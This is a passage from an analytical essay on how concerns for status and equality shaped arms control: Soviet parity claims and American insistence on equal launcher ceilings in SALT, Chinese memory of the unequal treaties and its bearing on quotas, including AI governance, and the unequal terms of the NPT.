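Three days after the arms agreements, Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Basic Principles, a declaration on how the two countries would conduct their relations. It called for recognizing each side's security interests "based on the principle of equality" and for renouncing the threat or use of force. The document did not limit any weapons, so Soviet enthusiasm for it is better evidence of a concern for status than the launcher totals are. Pilat likens its place in Soviet thinking about détente to that of the Sermon on the Mount, and says Soviet officials constantly repeated that parity had been recognized until 1979.

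*Pravda*, the Communist Party newspaper, wrote in February 1975 that America's leaders "were compelled to officially recognize" the military balance. In an interview for the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, a defender of the Soviet positions called parity an achievement of all the Soviet peoples, not just the military. Brezhnev spoke of running the world together with the United States.

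But recognition also had practical uses. If the Soviet Union was on good terms with Washington, it could hope for trade, credit, advanced technology and acceptance of the borders it had imposed on Europe. Good relations also mattered because Nixon's visit to Beijing three months earlier had raised the prospect of China and the United States working together against Moscow. The *Pravda* article also warned the Americans against trying to regain superiority. If they had officially accepted parity, Moscow could accuse them of breaking their word whenever they proposed a new weapon.

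### The rejection of March 1977

President Jimmy Carter wanted deeper cuts than his predecessor Gerald Ford had agreed to with Brezhnev at Vladivostok in 1974. His "comprehensive" proposal would have lowered the common ceiling from 2,400 missile launchers and bombers to between 1,800 and 2,000. It would also have halved the Soviet force of about 300 very large missiles, a type the United States did not have. As an alternative, Carter offered to sign the Vladivostok terms and postpone the disputes over American cruise missiles and the Soviet Backfire bomber.

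Secretary of State Cyrus Vance described both options to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, on 21 March. Dobrynin answered that neither offered a real basis for agreement and that the comprehensive one looked even worse, according to his record (Wilson Center Digital Archive, 1977). A week later Vance presented the proposals in Moscow, where Brezhnev and Gromyko rejected them. The Soviets considered Carter's plan a breach of the Vladivostok accord, according to the summary of the Soviet transcript, *Talks Between A.A.Gromyko and Cyrus Vance* (Wilson Center Digital Archive, 1977). In May Gromyko was still complaining that the proposals had been "one-sided" (Office of the Historian, *Editorial Note*).

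The new ceiling was equal, but the Soviet Union would have had to make larger cuts to meet it. Moscow had already argued that even the Vladivostok ceiling required cuts from the Soviet side alone, in a message held in the Wilson Center Digital Archive. It added that any further reductions must first satisfy "equality and equal security".

Oyos reports that the Soviets also resented Carter's criticism of their human rights record, his decision to publicise the proposals before sending them to Moscow, and his readiness to discard years of careful work. Oyos argues that missiles mattered more to Soviet prestige than to American prestige, because the Soviet Union lacked the economic strength to impress other countries. On that view, an equal cut would have reduced Soviet prestige more than American prestige.

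Still, Brezhnev would probably have rejected the plan even if Carter had presented it more respectfully. When the two met in Vienna in June 1979 to sign the SALT II treaty, Carter asked for a further cut of five per cent a year. Brezhnev refused again, even though Carter asked in person and they were meeting as equals.

### Rank, safety and the Soviet record

*Quest for Status* (Larson and Shevchenko) treats the desire for status as a main force in Russian foreign policy. The historian Sergey Radchenko reaches a similar conclusion from thousands of archival documents in his book *To Run the World*. Five scholars review the book in *The Soviet Search for Recognition as a Superpower* (Pomar, Stoner and colleagues). One of Radchenko's examples is the 1975 Helsinki Accords. Brezhnev made signing them a high priority because they recognised Soviet control of Eastern Europe as legitimate, even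 though he disliked their human rights promises. Kathryn Stoner, one of the reviewers, finds the case for recognition compelling but thinks that Radchenko neglects ideology, domestic politics and an economy that could no longer keep up.

*What History Can Teach* (Cameron 2020) offers an explanation that relies less on pride. It argues that arms control helped both superpowers contain dangers such as a nuclear-armed West Germany, the spread of nuclear weapons and restless allies. A government with these aims would value a place beside the United States because the two could manage such dangers together. Kato Tomosaburo had valued Japan's place among the naval powers for much the same reason.

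At Vladivostok in 1974, the Soviets stopped insisting that the American total include forward-based weapons and accepted equal ceilings. A government study in the Reagan Library calls this a significant concession. The concession suggests that Moscow placed some value on recognised parity, apart from the military count that Semenov had defended for five years. However, the accord let the Soviet Union keep its very large missiles, and in 1976 it began deploying the SS-20, a new missile aimed mostly at targets in Europe and Asia. The Soviet Union was still arming against the forward-based forces it had agreed to leave out of the count.

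Parity offered Moscow safety, bargaining power and rank all at once, so the Soviet demand for it does not show which of these was the motive. Minutes of the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, might help if they showed Brezhnev accepting a military disadvantage for the sake of recognition. For the SALT years, historians have had to rely heavily on memoirs, military writings and what Soviet officials told foreigners. Morriss complained in 1990 of "obsessive secrecy", and in the transcript of a 1994 conference of former officials, *SALT II and the Growth of Mistrust* (Savranskaya and Welch 1994), one speaker recalled that the lack of openness about Soviet strategy had been a real problem for the United States. Men who had defended "equal security" for years are unlikely to describe it in their memoirs as wounded pride.

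The record is much fuller for Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, and it favours the security explanation. Vigil finds that Gorbachev began with the old demand for extra missiles to offset American, British and French weapons in Europe. After meeting Western leaders, he became convinced that they did not intend to attack, and the Chernobyl nuclear disaster of 1986 made him more eager to leave the arms race. In 1987 he signed a treaty that required the Soviet Union to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States and did not limit British or French forces. The demand for equality faded as the fear of attack declined. Gorbachev may also have found another way to win respect, as a peacemaker, which Larson and Shevchenko would call social creativity.

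## American refusal of lower missile numbers after 1972

In 1934 Cordell Hull told Japan that equal security did not require equal armaments. In the 1970s the Soviet Union used much the same argument to justify having more missile launchers, but the United States rejected it. The Interim Agreement of 1972 had allowed the Soviet Union about 650 more launchers than the United States. No American government again accepted a lower launcher total, although the United States was richer and had roughly twice as many warheads.

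American doctrine gave little reason to mind having fewer missiles than the Soviet Union. Robert McNamara, defence secretary under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, argued in 1967 that no attainable lead in numbers would stop the Soviet Union from destroying the United States. In his view, the ability to retaliate after a surprise attack was what mattered. By official calculations, doubling the warheads used in retaliation from 400 to 800 would raise the share of Soviet industry destroyed by only 1 percentage point and the share of the population killed by 9 points.

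### What officials told each other in private

To find out why the numbers mattered anyway, Beaumont read more than a thousand declassified documents, mostly minutes and memoranda from top-level American meetings. He follows the arguments through the meetings to see which ones officials used to defend the positions that won. He makes no claim about private motives, and an admiral who warned about prestige may really have wanted more submarines. But the meetings were secret, and the records show what officials thought would persuade colleagues who already knew the military facts.

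On 6 March 1972 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, objected to the unequal freeze then under negotiation. They argued that numerical leads still matter when both sides have many weapons. They wrote that the United States should never sign an agreement that other nations "could perceive as a position of US strategic inferiority". A staff paper for the National Security Council that month said that extra Soviet submarines would bring little strategic advantage, but that the political and psychological advantages "could be significant".

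Beaumont describes the military as demanding equal launcher totals throughout the first round of talks, but the Joint Chiefs were more flexible in mid-1971. In *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (Moorer)*, Admiral Thomas Moorer told the defence secretary that the Chiefs could accept a freeze on total missiles at existing levels. They asked for equality only in the very large missiles that the United States lacked. The Army and Air Force chiefs wanted to halt all new launchers because they objected to the continuing Soviet buildup.

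Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, thought critics should compare the agreement with what would happen without one. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), White House notes from May 1972, also compares it with "the situation we would face in the absence of agreement". The Soviet Union was building missiles and submarines quickly, while the United States had no programme to add launchers, so a freeze stopped only the Soviet side. Nixon had wanted to deploy more submarine launchers fast, but in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, Kissinger told the Pentagon that its plans would not achieve this.

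Kissinger later called it "miraculous" that the freeze covered submarines when the Americans had "next to no chips". But they had at least one concession to offer. *Memorandum From the Assistant Secretary of Defense for Systems Analysis (Tucker)* explains to the defence secretary that, before the summit, Nixon offered to change the American position on missile defence sites if Moscow accepted limits on submarine missiles.

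In a critique of the agreement, the National Institute for Public Policy (2022) objected that Kissinger's comparison ignored missile levels at the start of the talks. Those levels would show how much the American position had worsened during the talks, but not whether refusing to sign would have reversed any of the loss.

### The Jackson amendment

Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat with presidential ambitions, complained that the agreement froze the United States into "sub-parity". He proposed an amendment calling for equality in any later treaty. Nixon supported the amendment because he wanted the agreement approved quickly, before the 1972 election. The Senate approved the agreement by 88 votes to 2, and the resolution approving it became law on 30 September.

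Jackson had asked for equal numbers of launchers, taking account of throw weight, the weight of warheads and related equipment a missile can carry. The final law was vaguer and only advisory. It urged the president to seek a treaty that would not hold American "intercontinental strategic forces" below the Soviet limits, but it did not define those forces by their launchers.

According to the U.S. State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the National Security Council*, Kissinger asked on 8 March 1973 whether equality should mean equality in the ability to strike first, the ability to strike back, launchers and warheads, or the ability to destroy the other country. He nevertheless ruled out serious differences in launchers and bombers, if only because other countries would "assume we are inferior".

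Kissinger counted about 2,500 Soviet launchers and bombers at the time and 2,260 American ones. A common ceiling of 2,500 would give the United States a right to build up, and he wondered whether that right was real or theoretical. Nixon answered that it "sure is theoretical". Two friendly senators had just told him that the Senate did not want to spend more on defence.

The Joint Chiefs wanted the right to equal totals anyway. In a memorandum of 2 May 1973, Moorer said it would be much better to agree on equal totals, even at 2,500, than to accept a treaty that gave the Soviets more launchers. He said equal totals would "protect our standing with third countries, our allies and our adversaries". To reach the ceiling, the United States could keep its old Polaris submarines and take B-52 bombers out of storage. Moorer also asked for an equal right to 313 very large missiles, and wrote "Jackson"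 in the margin beside this request. He hoped both sides would later come down to about 2,200, which would have required Soviet cuts, but he was willing to sign without those cuts.

### Two hundred launchers at Vladivostok

In autumn 1974 Brezhnev offered a deal that would have left the United States with 200 fewer launchers and bombers than the Soviet Union. President Ford refused it and obtained equal ceilings at Vladivostok in November. The SALT II treaty of 1979 kept the ceilings equal and lowered them.

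| Limit | Brezhnev's offer, 1974 | Vladivostok, 1974 | SALT II, 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet launchers and bombers | 2,400 | 2,400 | 2,400, then 2,250 |
| American launchers and bombers | 2,200 | 2,400 | 2,400, then 2,250 |
| Missiles with several separately aimed warheads, each side | 1,320 | 1,320 | 1,200 |

SALT II also kept the figure of 1,320, but as a combined limit on these missiles and on bombers carrying long-range cruise missiles. In April 1978, Vance reported in *Telegram From Secretary of State Vance to the Department of State* that Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, had accepted the separate limit of 1,200 on condition that the Americans accept a total of 2,250. The treaty's preamble, reprinted by the National Academies, contained the Soviet formula "equality and equal security", but the ceilings followed the American way of counting. The Senate never voted on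 the treaty after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, though each government said it would comply as long as the other did, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*.

The change from Brezhnev's offer to the Vladivostok accord is some of the best evidence in Beaumont's study. The Soviet Union could keep the same forces under either, and Ford won only the right to 200 more American launchers or bombers. Kissinger told him the difference had little military value. The extra 200 Soviet missiles would have one warhead each, so 67 American Minuteman III missiles, with three each, could carry as many warheads. The United States would have to keep obsolete missiles and bombers just to reach 2,200. Kissinger still advised Ford to insist on equality because of the "adverse political reaction" he might otherwise face.

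The United States hardly used the right to equal numbers that Ford had won. When Carter signed SALT II, the official American total was 2,283, including about 200 bombers in storage. Kissinger's advice to Ford concerned the reaction to the numbers, although a cautious government might have valued the right as a hedge in case relations worsened. Only weeks before giving that advice, Kissinger had doubted that Congress, the public or the allies held "such a simplistic view of the strategic balance".

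Beaumont finds the same concern with appearances in a dispute of December 1978 over whether an American bomber could carry 27 cruise missiles or 28. Gromyko joked that so small a difference would amuse the public. This is weaker evidence, because the two sides had begun much further apart. Time's *Vance and Gromyko work on the last details of an arms pact* reported that the Soviets wanted at most 20 per aircraft. The Americans wanted an average of about 30, because they were considering jumbo jets that could carry as many as 80. A dispute over one missile is normal near the end of bargaining, and the treaty settled on an average of 28.

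It was not the main obstacle either. *Message From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter* reports that on 23 December the talks soured over unarmed cruise missiles, and that the two sides were also still discussing the coding of data from missile tests. Such coding could prevent the Americans from checking Soviet compliance.

### The military case for equality

Beaumont argues that nobody in the meetings seriously defended launcher totals as the best measure of nuclear strength, and that even supporters of using the totals relied on how others would see them. Some officials did make a military argument. The U.S. Department of Defense's official history *SALT II* quotes a November 1972 letter from Defence Secretary Melvin Laird to Nixon. Laird wanted the Soviets to give up their advantages in missile numbers and throw weight. Otherwise, he argued, in a limited nuclear war they could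 "raise the ante more times than we" while holding enough weapons in reserve to deter a final American attack.

Paul Nitze, who represented the Pentagon at the talks until 1974, developed this fear most fully. The new Soviet SS-18 was big enough to carry many warheads, and Nitze expected it to threaten the American missiles in their silos. *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of Nitze, reports that he worried less about a surprise attack than about a crisis like the one over Cuba in 1962. He thought the Americans would have to back down if both governments believed that the Soviet Union would come out ahead in a nuclear exchange.

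Nitze's argument supports limiting the size of Soviet missiles much better than it supports equal totals. In March 1973 the CIA thought the Soviets would probably put 12 warheads on each large missile. On 313 missiles that would make 3,756 warheads, more than three for every American silo, and a common ceiling of 2,400 launchers would not have required the Soviets to remove any of them. Nitze's own 1969 plan addressed this problem by limiting each side to 500 land-based launchers and capping the size of each missile.

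The Joint Chiefs pressed hard for equal totals but were among the least worried about an attack on the silos. They thought such an attack would be "extremely difficult, if not impossible", according to the U.S. Department of Defense, and the Air Force thought others had greatly exaggerated the danger. Fear of a first strike is therefore a poor explanation of the Chiefs' position, though they may have worried, like Nitze, about what others believed.

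James Schlesinger, who became defence secretary in 1973, made both military arguments and arguments about appearances. In August 1974 Kissinger asked him about letting the Soviets have more launchers in exchange for an American lead in missiles with several warheads. Schlesinger refused because American submarine warheads were too weak and inaccurate to destroy Soviet silos. At a council meeting before the Vladivostok summit, he said that each side gained much less from additional multiple-warhead missiles beyond 600 or 700, and that he would not trade away the "visually very important equality in aggregates" to reduce their number.

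Ford obtained the equality that Schlesinger wanted for appearances, but not the limit on throw weight that Schlesinger wanted for military reasons. Beaumont thinks the Americans conceded the heavy missiles to get equal totals, since they did not press the issue at Vladivostok even when the Soviet side seemed divided. That is possible, but the Soviets might have refused a limit on throw weight however many launchers the Americans offered them. They had tested their first missile with several separately aimed warheads in August 1973 and were determined to use the technology on their large missiles.

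### The Chiefs and the Senate

The armed services could cite an equal ceiling above the existing American force when they asked for new submarines and bombers. They had already supported one agreement, in 1972, in return for weapons. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *The United States and SALT* (1979), a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs says he was deeply concerned about the imbalance in that agreement but supported it because Nixon firmly promised to modernise American forces. In 1976 Brent Scowcroft, then Ford's national security adviser, suspected that the Chiefs did not want a new agreement and would use "any convenient argument" against one.

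Long after he had left office, Moorer still argued in *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Thomas Moorer* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1986) that American forces should have grown as fast as Soviet ones because of the "perception factor", especially in the Third World. He no longer had a budget to defend, so he may well have believed it.

The Chiefs' opinion carried weight because SALT II, as a treaty, needed two-thirds of the Senate, so 34 senators could block it. The Interim Agreement had needed only a simple majority in each house of Congress. Kissinger thought that almost half the senators would be content with a force just large enough to deter an attack, well short of the two-thirds needed. An assessment in the Ford Library predicted that Congress would eventually approve any agreement that the Pentagon and the Joint Chiefs supported. Nixon had even let Jackson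 choose the general who represented the Chiefs at the talks.

The higher threshold could explain why Ford and Carter were less willing than Nixon to accept a lower number, even if none of them cared about rank, but not why the senators they feared wanted equality in launchers when the United States was ahead in warheads.

### How launchers became the score

In *The Construction of Status in Security Politics*, Beaumont (2024) argues that the rules of nuclear status emerged and became fixed during the talks. On his account, the Nixon administration helped make launcher numbers the measure of status when it backed Jackson's amendment. It also defended the 1972 agreement by saying that more American warheads made up for fewer launchers, which encouraged people to judge it by comparing totals. Officials then cited criticism of the agreement as proof that they could not sign another like it. Schlesinger,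 for example, recalled that the Japanese defence minister asked him why the United States had accepted an unequal deal.

Americans were counting launchers well before Jackson's amendment. Fear of a "missile gap" had spurred a crash building programme in the late 1950s, and in April 1970 American negotiators proposed a limit of 1,710 launchers for each side. The Joint Chiefs complained about perceived inferiority two months before Nixon signed the SALT agreements. Launchers were also easier to verify than warheads, because satellites could photograph silos but not the warheads inside the missiles. In a May 1973 memorandum, Moorer warned that nobody could reliably check a limit on smaller land-based missiles with several warheads.

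Other things changed between 1972 and 1974. The Watergate scandal forced Nixon from office and weakened Kissinger, who had overruled the Chiefs in 1972. The Soviet Union was also acquiring the warhead technology that had compensated the United States for having fewer launchers. Beaumont has a good answer to this last point, because Brezhnev's offer already included an equal limit on missiles with several warheads, which would have dealt with the problem.

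Launcher counts therefore predated the talks, but the talks probably made a lower count harder to accept. They produced two national totals that critics could quote, and after 1972 a president who accepted a lower total would have repeated a concession that Congress had asked him not to make. Beaumont found no sign that the Carter administration considered unequal totals. In January 1978 its defence secretary, Harold Brown, told Congress that American nuclear forces should neither be inferior to Soviet forces nor "be seen as" inferior. *Memorandum From the Acting Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (Jones)* endorsed this standard on the Chiefs' behalf.

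## How China remembers the unequal treaties

American officials in the 1970s feared that accepting a lower number than their rival would make their country look weaker. A Chinese government that accepted a lower number would also risk having the agreement compared to the "unequal treaties" that foreign powers forced on China from 1842 onwards. Chinese children study these treaties at school, and Chinese leaders still invoke that period, including when they talk about technology.

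### What made the treaties unequal

Britain won the First Opium War and dictated the Treaty of Nanking in 1842. China ceded Hong Kong Island, paid an indemnity and opened five ports to British trade. A supplementary treaty of 1843 let British officials try British subjects in China, a right known as extraterritoriality. It also promised Britain any privilege that China later gave another country. By the end of the Qing dynasty in 1912, eighteen countries had treaties that gave them special privileges in China, according to the Chinese history *被“废除不平等条约”遮蔽的北洋修约史(1912~1928)*.

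China received almost nothing equivalent in return. Qing diplomats quoted in the historian Dong Wang's *The Dissemination of International Law and the Study of the Unequal Treaties* contrasted China's uniform 5 per cent tariff on foreign goods with Western tariffs that reached 100 per cent on some items. The academic blog ant e explains that foreigners also ran China's customs service, on the basis of trade rules attached to the Treaty of Tianjin.

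A police raid on Shanghai gambling dens in 1929 shows how the foreign courts worked. In Wang's account, Chinese gamblers received up to 50 days in jail or fines of 200 to 450 dollars. Most British gamblers only had to promise to stay away, and the Spanish consular court released its nationals with a caution. Two Russians, whose country had given up extraterritoriality in 1924, went to jail for 50 days like the Chinese.

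The clauses closest to arms control came in 1901, after foreign armies put down the Boxer uprising and occupied Beijing. Eleven states imposed the settlement, the *Boxer Protocol* (1901), which the USC US-China Institute reproduces.

| Subject | What China accepted |
|---|---|
| Arms imports | A two-year ban on weapons, ammunition and materials used only to make them |
| Forts | Demolition of the Taku forts and any others that could block the route from Beijing to the sea |
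| Foreign troops | Permanent guards at the legations and garrisons at twelve points on that route |
| Money | 450 million taels of silver, with interest, payable until 1940 |

China could extend the ban on arms imports by two years at a time if the foreign powers thought it necessary. The Boxer Protocol did not cap the size of the Chinese army, so it was closer to an export ban than to the Washington naval ratio. Other clauses concerned honour alone. A Chinese prince had to travel to Berlin to express regret for the murder of the German minister, and China had to build a monument to the minister where he was killed.

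### From slogan to new treaties

The phrase "unequal treaties" became a popular slogan in the 1920s, when the Nationalist leader Sun Yat-sen called for the treaties to be abrogated. Wang found more than a dozen books from the period with the phrase in their titles. Both the Nationalists and the Communists demanded abrogation to win support, but according to the Chinese history of treaty revision, patient renegotiation recovered more rights than abrogation did. China regained control of its tariffs between 1928 and 1930. The United States and Britain gave up their courts in China in 1943, though Britain kept Hong Kong until 1997.

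Even formally equal treaties drew criticism in China. In 1926 China cancelled its old commercial treaty with Belgium, and two years later the two countries signed a new one that promised "perfect equality". But *Inequality and its Afterlives* (2026) explains that Belgium would give up its courts in China only as China opened its interior to foreign people and capital. The jurist Zhou Gengsheng attacked such reciprocity as a legal cover for continued exploitation, since Chinese firms were too weak to use the same rights abroad.

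Later Chinese jurists put more trust in formal equality. Wang Tieya, the most prominent of them, accepted that states differ in size and power but argued that this was no reason to deny them equal legal rights. A common ceiling would satisfy this principle. A ratio would be harder to defend, although China might accept one as a free exercise of its sovereignty. Zhou's objection would still apply to a common ceiling that only the richer state could reach.

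### Teaching humiliation

Under Mao Zedong, official histories presented the Communist revolution mainly as a victory over class enemies. The emphasis changed after the army crushed the Tiananmen protests in 1989 and communism collapsed in Europe. State media began to give the "century of humiliation" much more prominence in the early 1990s, according to *How Do Narratives of Historical Victimization in China Shape National Identity*, from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions. The government's patriotic education campaign taught that foreigners had humiliated a once great nation and that the Communist Party had rescued it.

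Schools and museums spread this message. A textbook passage that researchers adapted for a survey experiment described the Boxers as heroes resisting cruel foreigners. In the 1990s the government named a hundred sites as national bases for patriotic education, and about forty of them commemorated conflicts with foreign countries. In November 2012 Xi Jinping, the new party leader, announced his "Chinese dream" of national rejuvenation at a National Museum exhibition on China's recovery since the Opium War.

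In the official story, the century of humiliation ended in 1949, when the Communists took power. But the foreign courts had closed in 1943 under the Nationalists, so the later date credits the Communists with something their rivals had largely achieved.

In September 2025 Xi presided over a military parade for the eightieth anniversary of Japan's defeat and praised the Chinese as a people whom bullies cannot intimidate. The following month China's legislature created an annual day to commemorate the return of Taiwan, which Japan had taken by treaty in 1895. Xi has spoken of China's success as well as its humiliation. In a confident speech on 1 July 2026, he said that China had industrialised in decades when rich countries had needed centuries (Moritsugu, 2026, *Xi touts Chinese wisdom and solutions as a model for developing nations*).

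Chinese textbooks and speeches often sum up the period with the saying that backward countries get beaten. The saying is about security as much as rank, so an official who believes it could reject a lower limit either because it seems insulting or because weakness once led to invasion.

### Complaints about arms and technology rules

European governments stopped selling arms to China after the killings of 1989. When they considered lifting the embargo in the mid-2000s, Chinese officials called the embargo "political discrimination" and said that China did not plan to buy many European weapons anyway. Together, these statements suggest concern for status, but the assurance was also a sensible response to Europeans who feared large Chinese purchases.

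On AI, Beijing has asked for equal treatment in more general terms. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 declared that all countries should have "equal rights to develop and use AI", whatever their size or strength. Like Germany's 1932 demand for equality of rights, the initiative left the quantities open.

Xi referred to history more directly in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. He warned against repeating past wrongs as AI spreads, according to *Xi Jinping warns against creating ‘new historical injustices’ in AI era* (Ma, 2026). In the speech, he called for a "just and equitable" system of governance and asked how everyone could benefit from AI while the divide between countries was widening (Xi, 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). Analysts consulted for *Xi Jinping warns of ‘new historical injustice’ in AI* (CNA, 2026) connected the warning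 to a familiar story in China about how the country suffered for missing earlier technological revolutions. The warning also suited an audience of developing countries, many of which have colonial grievances of their own and far less compute than China.

### How humiliation spreads online

*Catching Fire* (Masterson, 2024) studied more than 1.6 billion posts on Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter. When users posted about national humiliation, their followers became more likely to post about it too, and to write in favour of using military force and maintaining China's territorial disputes. Masterson's explanation is that people who share a national identity can feel an insult on the nation's behalf and take cues from one another about how to react.

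An earlier version of the study, in Masterson's *National Humiliation and International Conflict* (2020), describes the data in detail. Chinese computer scientists had picked 200 users at random and collected posts that they and their followers, about two million people in all, wrote between August 2009 and March 2014. A research assistant labelled about 6,000 of the posts, and a program trained on these labels classified the rest.

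Only about one post in 4,000 presented China as the victim of a foreign humiliation. These posts were 11 percentage points more likely than others to mention a territorial dispute and 1.4 points more likely to call for force. The 1.4-point difference is large in relative terms, because only about one in 10,000 other posts called for force. Humiliation posts were no more likely to mention income inequality, so a general interest in politics does not seem to explain the pattern.

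Masterson also compared daily totals. An unusually large rise in humiliation posts was followed the next day by about 1,500 more posts on territory and 200 more calling for force, but the increase soon faded. Calls for force were also followed by more humiliation posts a few days later, so each may have increased the other.

The main difficulty is that users and their followers see the same news, so an event could anger everyone at once without anyone persuading anyone else. Posts about territory, for example, peaked in September 2012, when Japan's government bought disputed islands from a private owner. Masterson also notes that humiliation posts may embolden people who are already hawkish instead of changing minds. In a test, the program missed almost half of the humiliation posts and nearly three-quarters of the calls for force.

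The findings are still reasonable evidence that anger about humiliation can spread quickly in a crisis. They are weaker evidence about arms limits, because the posts were mostly about islands and war, and quota negotiations could last for years without a comparable shock.

### Do leaders fear this anger or use it?

Masterson argues in *How Emotional Contagion Could Lead to Conflict with China* (Australian Institute of International Affairs) that popular anger could force leaders to escalate a conflict they would rather avoid. The public is unlikely to overthrow a Chinese leader, but a leader who did fall could face prison or death. Leaders also grew up with the same stories as the public. Masterson cites the historian Sulmaan Wasif Khan, who attributes a threatening speech on Taiwan by Premier Zhu Rongji in 2000 to "blind nationalism" learned in childhood. But Zhu spoke three days before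 a Taiwanese presidential election and may have been trying to frighten voters away from the pro-independence candidate.

Other evidence suggests that leaders use the memory for their own purposes. Dong Wang argues in a book that rival Chinese parties kept retelling the history of the treaties to gain legitimacy. Masterson likewise expects politicians to promote stories of humiliation when they can blame their opponents for the humiliation. Gruffydd-Jones finds that foreign criticism is likely to cause a backlash only when it is front-page news and people share it widely. China's leaders have a good deal of control over what makes the front page and what people can share.

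The two views predict different outcomes when the government wants a deal. If public anger constrains leaders, leaders should sometimes abandon agreements they wanted and tried to defend. If leaders control the anger, it should subside when they need it to.

The best example of public anger constraining China's government is probably its June 2008 agreement with Japan to develop gas jointly in the East China Sea. Chinese nationalists called the agreement a sell-out, and the two governments never turned it into a treaty. But officials and energy companies had their own reasons to dislike sharing the gas, so public anger may not have been decisive.

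China has also accepted openly unequal terms. In May 1999 American bombs killed three Chinese journalists at the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and the Chinese authorities allowed large protests. Six months later the American and Chinese governments agreed on terms for China to join the World Trade Organization (WTO), although some critics in Beijing had compared an earlier draft with Japan's Twenty-One Demands of 1915. Under the final terms, other members could use a special rule to restrict surges of Chinese goods for twelve years, and could treat China as a non-market economy when calculating anti-dumping duties for fifteen.

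China thus accepted discriminatory rules in return for trade and membership of an important organization, the WTO. This is strong evidence that the memory of the treaties does not rule out every unequal agreement. But WTO law is technical, and few Chinese citizens could have said how much worse China's terms were than other members'. A single national quota would be much easier to compare with other countries' quotas.

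Under treaties of 1858 and 1860, Russia took roughly a million square kilometres from China, far more than Britain took at Hong Kong. China largely accepted those losses in the border settlement it completed with Russia in 2004, and its state media gave the concession little attention. China wanted a secure frontier and good relations with Moscow, and it could evidently keep this part of the century of humiliation out of public debate.

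The government can also change its tone quickly. In late April 2025, during a tariff war with the United States, the Chinese foreign ministry released a video vowing never to kneel. Two weeks later both countries cut their new tariffs by 115 percentage points for an initial 90 days. American tariffs stayed higher than China's, but the equal cuts made it easy for Beijing to present the truce as a deal between equals.

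These cases suggest that nationalist memory makes an unequal deal politically harder for Beijing to accept and affects how it presents the deal, but seldom prevents one that the leadership badly wants. The public may also be more flexible than Weibo posts suggest. Masterson cites surveys by the political scientist Andrew Chubb in which most Chinese respondents supported compromise over disputed islands, while those who got their news online were more hawkish. Still, the successful deals are a biased sample because they leave out any that leaders never proposed for fear of the reaction.

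Chinese negotiators also have an incentive to exaggerate the danger of a public backlash. If they can convince the Americans that the Chinese public would never accept a lower cap, they may get a higher one, much as American presidents could point to the Senate's power to reject a treaty.

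## The Non-Proliferation Treaty, an unequal treaty most states joined

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature on 1 July 1968, allows five of its members to have nuclear weapons and bars the rest, a much larger group, from having them. This inequality has no end date, whereas China's WTO terms were unequal for twelve to fifteen years. About 190 states have joined the NPT, and in 1995 its members chose to extend it indefinitely rather than for a fixed period. The treaty is strong evidence that governments will accept a lower formal rank.

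### What members give up and receive

The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. This covers the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China without naming them as the five. A state that first tested later can never qualify. The Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zu dem Vertrag vom 1. Juli 1968* (1973), the West German ratification bill, reprints the treaty with a government commentary.

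| Subject | Five nuclear-weapon states | All other members |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | May keep them but not pass them on | May not make or acquire them |
| Inspections | None required | Required for all peaceful nuclear material |
| Civilian nuclear energy | Full right to use it | Same right |
| Disarmament | Must negotiate in good faith | Must negotiate in good faith |
| Amendments | Each can block any change | Can block a change only while on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) |

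Many governments complained that the five nuclear-weapon states would escape inspection. President Lyndon Johnson answered in December 1967 that the United States would open all its nuclear facilities to the IAEA's inspectors except those important to national security, and Britain made a similar offer. These inspections could hardly prevent the United States from making bombs, which the treaty let it do at other sites, but they would put the same burden on American companies as on their German and Japanese competitors. The offer also made inspection look less like a mark of inferiority.

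The members without nuclear weapons received an "inalienable right" to civilian nuclear energy and a promise of the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. They were also promised disarmament talks, but with no deadline or set quantities. The preamble to the Versailles arms clauses had the same weakness.

For some members, the most valuable benefit was an ally's protection, which the treaty does not mention. In June 1968 the UN Security Council welcomed American, Soviet and British promises to help any treaty member threatened with nuclear weapons. The West German government pointed out that a veto could stop such help, and concluded that NATO was still the decisive guarantee of its safety.

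Most of the treaty's members gave up little by joining, because they could not have built a bomb in 1968 anyway. The states that could have built one are better evidence of whether states will accept unequal limits. The National Security Archive cites a 1966 American intelligence estimate that West Germany could produce enough fissile material for a weapon within two years. Japan, Sweden, Canada and Italy also had the industry for a weapons programme, and all five countries joined.

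### West Germany and a "Versailles of cosmic dimension"

West Germany had less to lose than its politicians' language suggested. In 1954 Chancellor Konrad Adenauer had promised not to make nuclear weapons on West German soil, in return for rearmament and membership of NATO. Under the NPT, West Germany also promised not to make them anywhere else, and not to acquire them or gain control over them. These promises were binding towards every member of the treaty, including the Soviet Union.

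Adenauer, by then retired, called the treaty a "Morgenthau-Plan squared", after the 1944 American proposal to strip Germany of its heavy industry. Franz Josef Strauss, the finance minister and leader of the Bavarian conservatives, called it a "Versailles of cosmic dimension". Schrafstetter (2024), in *The Long Shadow of the Past*, finds that many West Germans saw their lack of nuclear weapons as a symbol of second-class status beside Britain and France. But the option of acquiring them also gave Bonn something to trade with Moscow for German reunification, and a say over NATO's weapons mattered to a country that would be the battlefield in a nuclear war.

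Opponents also had security objections to the text. According to the Wilson Center's *The Federal Republic of Germany and the NPT, 1967-1969*, Strauss circulated a note, which he said came from "French friends", warning that Moscow could exploit ambiguous wording to push West Germany towards neutrality. The nuclear industry feared that inspections would hold back its reactors.

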